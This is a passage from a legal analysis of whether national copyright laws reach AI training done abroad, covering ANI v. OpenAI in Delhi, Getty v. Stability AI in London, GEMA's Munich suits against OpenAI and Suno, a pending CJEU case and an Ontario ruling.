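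A party that wins a case can still be at risk from a finding made against it. Suppose a landlord sues to evict a shopkeeper for subletting his shop. The judge finds that the shopkeeper did sublet, but that the landlord had consented, so the shopkeeper stays. If the landlord appeals and persuades the higher court that he never consented, the shopkeeper needs to be able to argue that he never sublet the shop.

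Order XLI Rule 22 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets him do that. It gives a respondent (the party answering an appeal) two options:

- defend the result by arguing that the lower court should also have decided another issue in its favour;
- file a cross-objection, a document in which the respondent brings its own challenge within the other side's appeal.

In 1976, Parliament added an explanation to the rule that lets a respondent file a cross-objection to an adverse finding even if it won on another ground. Order XLIII Rule 2 of the Code extends these rules "so far as may be" to appeals from orders, including orders refusing injunctions. OpenAI can therefore challenge the territorial finding while defending the refusal of an injunction.

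In *Banarsi v. Ram Phal* (2003), the Supreme Court explained when a respondent needs to file a cross-objection. A buyer had sued to enforce a sale of property, and the trial court had mainly given him his money back. The seller appealed. The buyer filed neither an appeal nor a cross-objection, but the appeal court ordered the sale anyway. The Supreme Court held that the appeal court had no power to improve the buyer's position when he had filed neither. He could still have defended what the trial court gave him on any ground, including one on which he had lost.

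OpenAI wants to keep the refusal of the injunction, so it doesn't strictly need a cross-objection. But as the Court noted in *Banarsi*, a court can still decide a cross-objection if the appellant withdraws the appeal or has it dismissed for failing to appear. If OpenAI made its argument only in a reply, ANI could withdraw its appeal and leave the July finding standing.

### What kind of filing did OpenAI make?

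Reuters says OpenAI's 21 November filing challenges part of the July ruling, but does not specify whether it is a cross-objection, an appeal or a reply. A reply would suggest that OpenAI mainly wants to protect its win, while a cross-objection would suggest that it wants to remove the territorial finding even if ANI gives up.

The dates make a separate appeal unlikely. Section 13 of the Commercial Courts Act allows 60 days to appeal in commercial disputes like this one. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, and OpenAI filed its document two months later. A court can excuse a delay, but OpenAI would have needed a good explanation.

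Section 13 also limits appeals against interim decisions to those listed in Order XLIII of the Code. ANI's appeal qualifies because the list includes refusals under Order XXXIX, Rules 1 and 2. A Delhi High Court order of 27 March 2026 shows that ANI had applied under those rules. OpenAI had successfully opposed that application, so it would have struggled to show that the refusal gave it anything to appeal against.

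A cross-objection is more plausible, though its timing isn't straightforward either. A respondent has one month to file one after receiving notice of the hearing date, unless the court allows longer. The judges issued notice on 15 September, more than two months before OpenAI's filing, but there is no public record of when OpenAI received it or whether the judges allowed more time. A reply would raise neither problem. Reuters writes that OpenAI "wants that finding overturned", which fits a cross-objection slightly better, but a journalist might well describe a reply the same way.

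### How much can the Division Bench change?

Appeal judges in India have limited room to interfere with interim orders. In the leading case, *Wander v. Antox* (1990), a single judge refused an interim injunction in a trade mark dispute, a Division Bench granted it, and the Supreme Court restored the refusal. The Court held that appeal judges should not replace the first judge's discretion with their own just because they would have decided differently. They may intervene if the judge acted arbitrarily, capriciously or perversely, or ignored settled principles on injunctions.

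ANI faces the same sequence of decisions. To get its injunction, it must show more than that Justice Bansal could reasonably have ruled in its favour. It must also overcome his findings against it on all three requirements for an injunction. If the bench agrees that money could compensate ANI, it can dismiss the appeal despite any doubts about fair dealing.

*Wander* gives less protection to the finding OpenAI is challenging. Whether an order would do more harm than good is a matter of judgment, on which sensible judges may disagree. But whether section 14 of the Copyright Act covers a copy made in Virginia is mostly a question of law, on which the bench has less reason to defer. The same is true of whether "private use" includes a company's internal copying, so ANI can also ask the bench to reconsider part of the fair dealing finding afresh.

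The bench might decide neither point. Appeal judges can leave difficult questions for trial when they don't need the answers, and the evidence about where OpenAI's crawlers ran is missing. OpenAI's filing raises the territorial question, but the judges don't have to answer it if they can uphold the refusal on other grounds. The July finding would then remain in place, still provisional.

### OpenAI's reasons

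OpenAI has not publicly explained why it is challenging this finding, and it did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment. Its territorial argument predates the ruling and was reported at the time in Bar and Bench's *ChatGPT data not stored in India, Copyright Act does not apply*. Reuters writes that the finding "could expose global AI firms to lawsuits from Indian publishers", an assessment OpenAI may well share.

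OpenAI's motives can therefore only be inferred from how the finding could affect it. The most convincing explanation is that OpenAI wants a second defence. Fair dealing is currently the only thing that defeats ANI's training claim in law, because Justice Bansal rejected OpenAI's arguments on storage and territory. If the bench rejects fair dealing too, nothing else in the July ruling would excuse the copying, but a successful territorial argument would still defeat the claim for copies made abroad.

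These two defences are compatible. OpenAI can argue that Indian law doesn't govern the training and that, if it does, the training was fair dealing. Lawyers routinely argue in the alternative like this. OpenAI may still look awkward relying on ChatGPT's benefits to Indian users while denying that Indian copyright law covers how it built the model, but the difficulty is more political than legal.

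OpenAI may also be preparing for the trial. If it didn't challenge the finding now, it could still argue the point later, but ANI could tell the trial judge that the only Indian court to consider it had sided with ANI. Provisional rulings can matter in practice even when they don't bind anyone. Discussing the fair dealing side of the case, exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI* says the order "changes the immediate terrain" for publishers.

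A favourable ruling from two judges would help OpenAI more than simply having no unfavourable one. If the bench held that the Act does not cover copies made abroad, ANI would probably have to focus on finding copies made in India. OpenAI might then have less to disclose about its training in the United States, though ANI would still want records of where the crawlers first saved its articles.

The finding could also encourage suits by other copyright owners. Jha lists the Times Group, Hindustan Times, the India Today Group and The Hindu among the members of the Digital News Publishers Association, which supported ANI. Fair dealing might not defeat every such suit, because its fairness test depends on facts such as lost sales and how OpenAI obtained the work. The territorial defence doesn't depend on those facts, so if it succeeded, it would apply equally to a novel, a song or a paywalled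 article, provided that OpenAI made all its copies abroad.

Courts outside India might also take notice. Geist, a Canadian law professor, thinks the July ruling may be among the most consequential copyright decisions on AI so far. Foreign judges don't have to follow it, but publishers' lawyers could cite the territorial finding in any country where people use a chatbot trained elsewhere.

OpenAI probably filed the challenge mainly to have a second line of defence, which would justify the filing even if it cared about neither the trial nor other suits. The challenge carries some risk. Justice Bansal's reasoning on territory is thin, and the bench might support the same conclusion with a better argument, for instance that a crawler copies a page both where the page leaves a server and where it arrives. Single judges in Delhi would give the bench's ruling more weight than his. OpenAI presumably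 thinks the risk worth taking, and with fair dealing already under appeal, it has no obvious reason to hold back its other main defence.

### Four possible results

The bench could separately uphold or reverse the fair dealing finding and the finding that Indian law can apply. The table shows how each of the four combinations would affect the training claim, though any result would still be provisional.

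| | Indian law can apply (territorial finding upheld) | Indian law cannot apply to training abroad (territorial finding reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair dealing upheld | The claim fails because Indian law permits the copying. This has been the position since July. | The claim fails for two independent reasons. |
| Fair dealing reversed | ANI has a prima facie claim under Indian law. | The claim fails for copies made abroad but could succeed for any copy made in India. |

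If the bench upholds the fair dealing finding, OpenAI wins on the training claim whether or not its territorial challenge succeeds. But if the bench also reverses the territorial finding, ANI would have to overturn two rulings instead of one to revive that claim at trial or in the Supreme Court.

The challenge matters most if the bench reverses the fair dealing finding. Suppose OpenAI's crawler saved ANI's report of a cricket match on a server in Virginia. If Indian law can apply, that copy is provisionally an infringement, and ANI could pursue damages for it at trial. To get an injunction, ANI would also have to meet the other two requirements. If Indian law cannot apply, ANI has no Indian claim for the Virginia copy and would have to rely on American law.

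Reversing both findings would make a company that trained a model in Bengaluru on the same cricket report liable under Indian law, while OpenAI would not be. Justice Bansal wanted to help Indian developers, and judges who share that aim may hesitate to produce this result. That would be a reason to be careful about rejecting fair dealing, but not to extend the Act abroad.

The output claim survives in all four cases because it concerns answers that ChatGPT gave in Delhi. But reversing the fair dealing finding would not help ANI win that claim, because the judge rejected ANI's examples for lack of substantial copying. ANI will probably need better examples at trial.

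## What happened to the claim about training abroad in Britain?

Getty Images, which licenses photographs and film, brought a claim over AI training in a London court almost two years before ANI sued in Delhi. It dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. As a result, no English judge ruled on whether British copyright law could cover training abroad.

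The defendant was Stability AI, an English company whose model, Stable Diffusion, generates images from written descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of images from its websites. The training used parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, with their captions, compiled by a non-profit in Hamburg. The list contained no pictures, so someone had to download each image before a model could train on it. According to the trial judgment, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Stability said this happened on Amazon servers outside the UK. Those servers stored the images and then made temporary copies in the memory of the chips that did the training (para 48).

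### Why the claim survived in 2023

In July 2023 Stability asked the court to dismiss the training claim without a trial, which an English court can do if a claim has no real prospect of success. Getty alleged that Stability had downloaded its images on servers or computers in the UK, so the dispute was mainly about facts. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused the application. Stability's evidence pointed strongly to training abroad, but she thought it left questions that the company's documents might resolve. Stability had its headquarters in London, so it was at least plausible that some of the work had happened there.

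Getty had to show that the training took place in Britain because section 16 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the owner the exclusive right to copy a work "in the United Kingdom". Section 14 of India's Copyright Act has no such words, so ANI has an argument that Getty did not have, although the rest of the Indian Act gives that argument little support.

### Abandoned, then dismissed

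The trial began on 9 June 2025, and Getty dropped the training claim shortly before closing submissions. In a letter of 20 June, it said the decision reflected "the impact of oral evidence". It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples.

By then Getty accepted that the training had taken place outside the UK. Justice Smith made no finding about where it happened because Stability had not asked for one (para 48). The news site SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes her as writing that Getty "may be able to maintain such a case" in the country where the training took place. Her remark fits the usual view that each country's law governs copying on its own territory, but she did not have to rule on whether British law could also cover copying abroad.

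In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court of Justice dismissed the training claim in December 2025, but the judge required the order to record that Getty had abandoned it. She did not want anyone to suggest later, "whether in the UK or elsewhere", that the court had adjudicated on it (para 6).

Professor Scaria mentioned in Delhi that Getty had not pressed its training claim. The Delhi High Court judgment supports his statement with a footnote that cites the wrong decision, [2025] EWHC 38 (Ch). Justice Smith gave that procedural ruling on 14 January 2025, five months before Getty abandoned the training claim. It concerned whether one photographer's company could sue on behalf of other copyright owners, of whom Getty thought there were more than 50,000. The trial judgment of 4 November 2025 is [2025] EWHC 2863 (Ch). The wrong citation doesn't undermine what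 Scaria said.

### Can a model be an "infringing copy"?

Getty still had a claim that did not depend on where the training took place. It alleged secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies rather than making them. Section 22 of the British Act prohibits importing an "article", other than for private and domestic use, if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is an "infringing copy". Section 23 applies similar rules to selling and distributing such articles.

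Section 27(3) sets a hypothetical test for articles made abroad. Suppose a printer in Manila prints a British novel without permission, and a shop in Leeds imports the books. The court asks whether the printing would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in the UK. If so, the books are infringing copies, and the shop is liable if it knew or had reason to believe that they were. The shop infringes by importing the books into Britain, so the claim against it doesn't require British law to have governed the printer in Manila.

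Getty argued that Stable Diffusion should be treated like the books. People in the UK had downloaded versions of the model, perhaps millions of times. Getty said the model was an infringing copy if training it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

Stability's first argument was that an "article" had to be a physical object. Justice Smith rejected this. The Act treats storing a work electronically as copying it, and she saw no reason why Parliament would protect an owner against a copy on a disk but not the same copy in cloud storage (paras 579–590). She also held that downloading a model to a computer in the UK counts as importing it.

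Getty lost because the court held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy". Getty had argued that, under section 27, whether an article is an infringing copy depends only on how it was made. Making Stable Diffusion involved copying photographs, so on this view it didn't matter whether the model still contained any. Getty relied on *Sony v. Ball*, a 2004 case in which an English judge held that a memory chip was an infringing copy even though it held the copied data for only a fraction of a second.

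Justice Smith thought *Sony v. Ball* helped Stability. The chip in that case had been an infringing copy only while it held the data. Stable Diffusion's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, had never held any of Getty's pictures, so the model had never been a copy of them (paras 597–600). One of the experts explained that the images on the LAION-5B list took up around 220 terabytes, while the weights of an early version of the model fitted into a 3.44-gigabyte file, which is about 64,000 times smaller.

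The model is too small to contain all its training images, but it could still contain a few. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on. But Getty did not allege that the weights contained any of its works, and there was no evidence that the model had memorised one (para 559). The ruling therefore does not prevent another copyright owner from bringing the same kind of claim with evidence of memorisation.

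Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, also warned that companies could avoid British copyright by copying abroad and importing the results. Justice Bansal had the same worry about India. Justice Smith answered that Parliament could not have meant the import rule to cover a model that was not an infringing copy (para 602). She had already worked out what the words meant from the rest of the Act, and she did not think the risk of evasion justified a wider meaning. Without that earlier reasoning, her answer would be circular, because whether the model was an infringing copy was the point in dispute. Justice Bansal relied on the risk of evasion without identifying words in the Indian Act that covered the copying.

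The judgment's ruling on remote services would matter more to a company like OpenAI. Stability also offered Stable Diffusion through DreamStudio, a website that ran the model on servers outside the UK. Getty accepted that using DreamStudio brought no copy of the model into the country, and Justice Smith held that a remote service of this kind could never amount to secondary infringement (para 604). ChatGPT normally works the same way for a user in Delhi, so the British import rule would not cover that use even if India had the rule and read it as Getty wanted. The rule would instead apply to developers who let people download their models, which seems strange when both kinds of developer may have copied the same works.

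### The appeal

Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. She said it raised a question of law that no court had considered before and on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Getty had until 3 February 2026 to file its appeal, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear it in November 2026, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The court does not appear to have published a decision by early December.

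Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, expect the appeal to depend on the meaning of "infringing copy" and probably of "article". They note that the appeal will not address whether Stable Diffusion stores copies of the works it was trained on. It also does not include the abandoned training claim.

If Getty won, a developer who trained a model abroad could therefore be liable for distributing it in Britain, but that would not show that British law governs the training itself. ANI could call that sensible policy. But the British Parliament adopted the policy by prohibiting particular acts in the UK and writing a special test for articles made elsewhere, and India's import rule does not contain the same test.

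### Suing in England under American law

An English court can also hear a claim that someone infringed a *foreign* copyright. The leading case is *Lucasfilm v. Ainsworth*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011. Andrew Ainsworth had made the Stormtrooper helmets for the first *Star Wars* film, and decades later he sold replicas from his workshop in England, some to customers in the United States. Lucasfilm sued him in England under both British and American copyright law.

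The British claim failed because the judges decided that the helmet was a film prop rather than a sculpture, which would have had stronger protection. They also held that an English court could decide whether Ainsworth had infringed Lucasfilm's American copyright. He lived in England, so the court had power over him, and it could apply American law to his sales in America.

This avoids the problem with Justice Bansal's finding, because the court applies the law of the place where the defendant acted rather than its own country's statute. In the example of the Delhi shopkeeper who had a photographer's picture printed as posters in Texas, the photographer could sue him in Delhi if Indian courts followed *Lucasfilm*, but she would have to prove that he broke American law.

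Stability is an English company, so Getty could presumably have used this route in London. Getty also sued in the United States, where it alleges that the training took place, and refiled that suit in Northern California in August 2025. Suing in the United States was probably more practical, because Stability's obvious defence under American law is fair use. An English judge would have had to rely on expert witnesses to decide whether fair use applied, a question on which American judges disagree.

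This route would be harder for ANI. *Lucasfilm* does not bind Indian courts, though they often consider British decisions. Section 62(2) of India's Copyright Act, which lets ANI sue where it has its office, applies only to suits under that Act, so ANI would need to establish jurisdiction through OpenAI's business in Delhi. It would also have to sue under American copyright law, and OpenAI's defence would be American fair use instead of Indian fair dealing. Such a claim is still conceivable, since The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that a Munich court has already applied American law to training in the United States.

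### How far does the British case help OpenAI?

OpenAI can fairly say that Getty, a large company with experienced lawyers, gave up its training claim when it could not show copying in Britain. But Getty's decision is weak evidence of what Indian law requires. Getty sued under a statute that expressly limits the owner's right to acts in the UK, and it had claimed that the copying happened on machines there. Justice Smith did not have to decide whether copying can happen partly in the country that sends a web page, and ANI's case depends heavily on that question.

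The two courts also had different evidence. The London trial came after the parties had exchanged documents, and Getty could cross-examine Stability's witnesses. Justice Bansal had no comparable evidence about OpenAI's crawlers. His July finding is closer to Justice Smith's 2023 refusal to dismiss Getty's claim early. Both judges declined to end a claim based on the defendant's account of where the work took place. Justice Smith declined because the facts were uncertain, while Justice Bansal added a legal theory under which training on American servers might still fall under Indian law.

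If the Division Bench rejects that theory and leaves the facts for trial, ANI will be roughly where Getty was in 2023, and possibly in a weaker position. Stability was a London company, so Getty had an obvious place to look for British copies, whereas OpenAI told the Delhi court in January 2025 that it had no office in India. Getty pursued its training claim from January 2023 to June 2025 before concluding that it could not prove the copying had happened in Britain. ANI would benefit from asking for OpenAI's crawling records early.

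## How did courts in Munich and Ontario deal with companies that train in the United States?

GEMA, which licenses music in Germany for composers, lyricists and publishers, has won cases in Munich against two American AI developers without showing that either trained a model in Germany. It based its case against OpenAI on copies of song lyrics in the models and in ChatGPT's answers. In its case against Suno, whose software generates music, GEMA also complained about training in the United States, and the judges decided that part of the claim under American law. An Ontario judge agreed to hear Canadian newspapers' case against OpenAI but did not decide whether Canada's Copyright Act covers training abroad.

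### Song lyrics in OpenAI's models

GEMA sued two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, on 13 November 2024, according to CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2026). That was six days before the first hearing of ANI's case in Delhi. The disputed lyrics were by nine German songwriters and included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and a birthday song by Rolf Zuckowski. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* summarises GEMA's argument that the models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT gave them to users largely unchanged.

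The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025 (case 42 O 14139/24). GEMA had excluded web search, so the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers had to come from the models. The judges held that storing lyrics in a model is copying, even if they are stored only as numbers that make one word likely to follow another. According to RTÉ, the court based GEMA's claims on both "the reproduction of the texts in the language models" and the copies in the answers.

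Both kinds of copy can be in Germany even if the training took place in Texas. A company that puts the model on a German server also puts the memorised lyrics there. When someone in Munich asks ChatGPT for the words of "Atemlos", the answer appears in Munich. GEMA therefore didn't need German law to cover anything OpenAI did in the United States.

The Munich judges rejected OpenAI's argument that users produce the chatbot's answers and are responsible for them. They also refused to apply the German exception for text and data mining because, in their view, it covers the copying needed to analyse a text but not keeping the whole text in a model. They accepted that a developer may find it hard to remove a lyric from a finished model, but Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that they still made the developer responsible for preventing further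 infringement.

The ruling looks hard to reconcile with Getty's defeat in London a week earlier, but GEMA had the evidence of memorisation that Getty lacked.

ANI could try the same approach in India, where an article memorised in a model on an Indian server would probably count as a copy. ANI would have to prove both that the model had memorised the article and that the server was in India, and its nine examples of ChatGPT's answers didn't prove either.

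OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The court has not yet said whether it accepts the reasoning on memorisation.

### Suno's models on German servers

GEMA sued Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in January 2025. The same chamber of the Munich court gave judgment on 31 July 2026 (case 42 O 763/25), a week after Justice Bansal's ruling in Delhi. The case concerned the music, not the lyrics, of six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that Suno accepted that its training data included the songs and that it had extracted recordings from YouTube. To extract them, Suno had circumvented the "rolling cipher", a technical measure that YouTube uses to prevent downloading.

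GEMA gave Suno's software the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no instructions about melody or harmony. GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts per song, according to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). The judges found that two versions of the model, v3.5 and v4, contained the songs in a reproducible form. These models were on servers in Germany, as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes, so storing the songs in them infringed the reproduction right in the German Copyright Act.

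The judges also held Suno responsible for the songs its software generated in Germany. Suno had blamed GEMA's prompts, which it called complex and highly specific. The judges considered them simple and open-ended because they didn't specify the music. Justice Bansal, who called ANI's request for an exact quotation adversarial, was more willing to blame the user. The Munich view seems more convincing on its facts, because lyrics don't specify a tune.

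GEMA also claimed that Suno made the songs available to the public, which in German law means that people can get a work at a time they choose. The judges were not satisfied that this was true of a song that might take 176 identical prompts to appear, but GEMA won on the broader right to communicate works to the public.

These findings were enough to stop Suno from offering the infringing models in Germany. But GEMA wanted developers to pay for training as well as for outputs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). A developer could avoid liability for German copies by keeping its models off German servers and filtering their outputs, which would leave GEMA with no fee for the training.

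### A rule for travelling showmen

The Munich court first had to decide whether it could hear a claim about copying that both sides said had happened only in the United States. Conflict of Laws' *Muscles from Munich* (2026), written the day after the March hearing, explains that Germany has no separate code on when its courts can hear claims against defendants from outside the EU. German courts instead apply the rules that allocate domestic cases between towns.

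Section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act governs where collecting societies such as GEMA can sue. Under its first paragraph, a society must sue where the infringement happened or where the infringer is based. If that would send several disputes with the same infringer to different courts, the second paragraph lets the society bring them all in one of those courts. This provision was traditionally meant for travelling showmen. If a fairground operator played GEMA's songs without a licence in Hamburg, Cologne and Munich, GEMA could sue in Munich over all three performances.

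The judges applied this rule across borders. Suno's copies and outputs in Germany gave them jurisdiction under its first paragraph. Its second paragraph let GEMA add a claim over the American training because the infringer was the same, and did not require the acts to be the same.

The wording of section 131 doesn't limit it to disputes within Germany, but applying it beyond them stretches a rule about convenience a long way. Conflict of Laws calls the result "exorbitant", a term lawyers use for a rule that lets claimants sue at home even when the dispute has only a weak link to that country. It suggests one possible justification: German law regulates collecting societies heavily and makes them grant licences on appropriate terms. That may be a reason to treat GEMA better than a record label, which can't use section 131 at all, but it is a weaker reason for making a Massachusetts company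 defend its American conduct in Munich.

A news agency in ANI's position could not have used this rule in Germany, because it is not a collecting society.

### American fair use in a German court

The judges found that American law, rather than German copyright law, applied to the training because GEMA was claiming protection in the United States for copying done there. Under Article 8 of the EU's Rome II Regulation, courts decide a copyright claim by the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, even if that country is outside the EU.

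German judges must find out for themselves what the relevant foreign law is. They often appoint an expert, but this chamber studied the American statute and cases itself, partly in the library of Munich's Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. It then went through the four factors in the American fair use statute, which SKW Schwarz sets out from the full judgment, and decided all four against Suno:

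- **Purpose of the use.** Suno's software had generated recordings that closely resembled the originals and had not transformed them. The judges treated the circumvention of YouTube's protection as evidence of bad faith.
- **Nature of the works.** The outputs used creative parts of the songs, not just facts or ideas.
- **Amount used.** The copies were unlike the private intermediate copies that American courts allow when programmers study how software works, because the songs reached the public through the outputs.
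- **Effect on the market.** The outputs could replace the originals. Tutorials on YouTube even showed people how to make cover versions with Suno, and the company had not met its burden of proving that the market suffered no harm.

Suno could point to *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two American decisions that found AI training to be fair use. The Munich judges distinguished them because the claimants in those cases had not shown outputs that closely reproduced their works. The judge in *Bartz* had said the case would have been different with such outputs.

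Justice Bansal and the Munich judges both connected training with outputs, but for different purposes. Paragraph 54 of the Delhi judgment uses the connection to help bring American copying within Indian law. The Munich judges were already applying American law, and they considered outputs because fair use depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. The Munich approach is easier to justify. Bristows obscures the difference when it says that training outside the EU can cause "German copyright liability", because GEMA's damages for the American training rest on the American Copyright Act.

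The decision against Suno would be of limited help to ANI, even if ANI could bring an American claim. Suno lost on fair use largely because its outputs resembled the songs, but Justice Bansal provisionally found that ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to ANI's articles. News reports also contain more unprotected facts than songs do.

### Should German judges decide whether Americans broke American law?

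The main criticism is that the ruling ignores comity, the respect one country's courts show for another's laws and courts. *Throwing comity to the wind*, posted on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World on the day of the ruling, calls this part of the ruling "stunning" and argues that countries normally leave conduct abroad to the courts where it happened. It also notes that the EU itself relied on this kind of argument in *Abitron v. Hetronic*, an American trade mark case.

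*Abitron* is not a very good comparison for the Munich ruling. Hetronic wanted American trade mark law to cover sales made in Europe, and the EU objected. The Munich judges applied American law to copying done in the United States, so Suno kept its defence under that law. The EU's objection fits the Delhi finding better, at least if that finding means that India's Copyright Act governs a copy made in Virginia.

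Courts also often apply foreign law, and *Lucasfilm* allows English courts to do so in copyright cases. GEMA had the practical argument that the court was already examining the models, the prompts and the six songs for the German claims, and that much the same evidence was relevant to fair use.

Still, the critics have a point about how far the judges went. Unlike Lucasfilm, GEMA sued outside the defendant's home country. If a German court gets American fair use wrong, no American appeals court can correct it. When the Munich court ruled, two of the three major record labels were suing Suno in the United States, and a hearing was pending in Massachusetts on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial. The German ruling doesn't bind that judge.

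The objection is strongest against the injunction. The judges ordered Suno to stop copying the six works "within the territory of the United States of America" to train a music model, in Bristows' translation. *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the penalty applies to each breach. The law firm Freshfields lists the order among the judgment's controversial findings because it concerns only American copyrights and acts on American soil. If American judges later hold that this kind of training is fair use, Suno could face a German penalty for copying that was lawful where it took place. Damages for past copying would interfere less, because they wouldn't control what Suno does in Massachusetts from now on.

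An appeal court could overturn the American part of the judgment and leave the German findings in place. The judgment was still open to appeal when SKW Schwarz wrote about it on 13 August. A losing party in Germany normally has a month to appeal after receiving the full judgment, so Suno has presumably decided by now whether to appeal.

### Like Company v. Google

The Munich judges refused Suno's request to refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, saying that the Court's earlier rulings were clear enough. The Court already has a case about AI, *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25), but it may not settle much about training.

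Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reused articles from its websites. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that Like Company relies on an EU right that protects press publishers against online uses of their publications, not on copyright. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

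In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He found no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of them. He added that the EU exception for text and data mining generally permits training.

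Szpunar was stricter about answers produced by retrieval. He advised that they may infringe copyright if the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still use the facts. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as a loss for Google, but his view of training was more favourable to the company.

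*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) accepts that EU law can regulate the chatbot's answers without violating the principle of territoriality. It addresses training outside the EU only in the part on hypothetical questions, and the Advocate General warns that his views on those questions are sometimes provisional.

Szpunar had earlier seemed interested in an approach like Justice Bansal's chain of events. At the March hearing, he suggested looking at the whole sequence of acts together. Guadamuz (2026) found this suggestion "particularly problematic" in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*. In the November opinion, Szpunar analysed training and answers separately.

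The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating. If they follow it, the Munich Higher Regional Court will probably have to decide the OpenAI appeal without a binding EU ruling on memorisation, unless it refers questions of its own.

### Toronto Star v. OpenAI

In November 2025, Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court refused to dismiss a lawsuit that Canadian news organisations had brought against OpenAI (*Toronto Star v. OpenAI*, 2025 ONSC 6217). The plaintiffs, who include the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, allege that OpenAI infringed their copyright, broke their websites' terms of use and unjustly enriched itself.

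OpenAI argued that the Ontario court had no power over a claim about copying outside Canada. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) separates the reach of the statute from three questions about the court's power: whether it can hear this type of dispute, whether it has power over these parties, and whether it can make orders that take effect abroad. Justice Kimmel decided only the first two of these questions.

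She held that her court can hear any type of claim unless a statute or an agreement removes that power, and that the reach of the Copyright Act did not affect it. The court's power over the parties depended on their connections with Ontario. She found that some of the OpenAI companies did business in the province, that the publishers had a good arguable case of infringement there, and that their terms of use were contracts connected with Ontario. She kept six OpenAI companies in the case and released four. OpenAI also failed to persuade her that a court elsewhere would be more suitable.

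Justice Kimmel's reasons for finding an arguable infringement resemble Justice Bansal's chain of events. The publishers alleged that OpenAI scraped articles from computers in Canada, sent the data abroad, and used it to build products sold to Canadians. Justice Kimmel relied on *SOCAN*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that Canadian copyright law could cover an internet transmission sent from or received in Canada. But she used this reasoning only to decide whether to hear the case. OpenAI had not used a procedural rule that would have required her to decide how far the Act reaches, and she left OpenAI free to raise the point later. National Law Review's *No Office, No Problem* (2026) correctly describes the Act's reach as a question about the merits.

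The same article goes too far in concluding that companies can't avoid Canadian liability by operating abroad when people feel the effects in Canada. Justice Kimmel did not find OpenAI liable. The article also relies on *Munchkin v. Angelcare*, in which a Canadian appeal court said that a foreign company couldn't escape liability for arrangements that caused infringement in Canada. That ruling depends on an infringement in Canada, which OpenAI disputes.

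Sookman criticises the judge's use of *SOCAN* because that case concerned communicating works to the public, not copying them. He cites two later decisions, *Sirius* (2010) and *Maier Estate* (2024), which held that for copying, the only place that matters is where someone fixes the copy in material form. On that view, if OpenAI's crawler fetched an article from a server in Toronto and first saved it in Virginia, the Canadian Act would not cover the saved copy.

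Those two cases may be more useful to OpenAI in Delhi than *Toronto Star* is to ANI. They don't bind an Indian court, but they directly address whether the source of a copy matters. Since Justice Bansal drew on Canadian law for fair dealing, OpenAI could reasonably ask the Division Bench to consider Canadian law on territorial scope too.

OpenAI is appealing Justice Kimmel's decision, according to Sookman. If the appeal fails, OpenAI can still argue at trial that the Copyright Act does not cover its training. The publishers would also have their contract claim, which does not depend on the Act's reach. Sookman doubts that claim because the judge did not examine whether OpenAI knew of the websites' terms or had accepted them.

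### Four routes to a foreign developer

The table below omits *Toronto Star* because the court decided only that the publishers could sue in Ontario. In each of the four routes, the claimant must also prove that it owns the relevant right, and the developer may have a defence. Under the Delhi route, a publisher does not have to prove memorisation, similar outputs or foreign law, but this route has the least legal support, and Justice Bansal adopted it only provisionally.

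| Route | Example | Whose copyright law applies | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in the model at home | *GEMA v. OpenAI*; *GEMA v. Suno* | The claimant's country | The model contains the work in a form that can reproduce it, and a copy of the model is stored in that country. |
| Outputs at home | *GEMA v. OpenAI*; *GEMA v. Suno*; ANI's output claim | The claimant's country | Outputs in that country reproduce or communicate protected parts of the work, and the developer is responsible for them, not just the user. |
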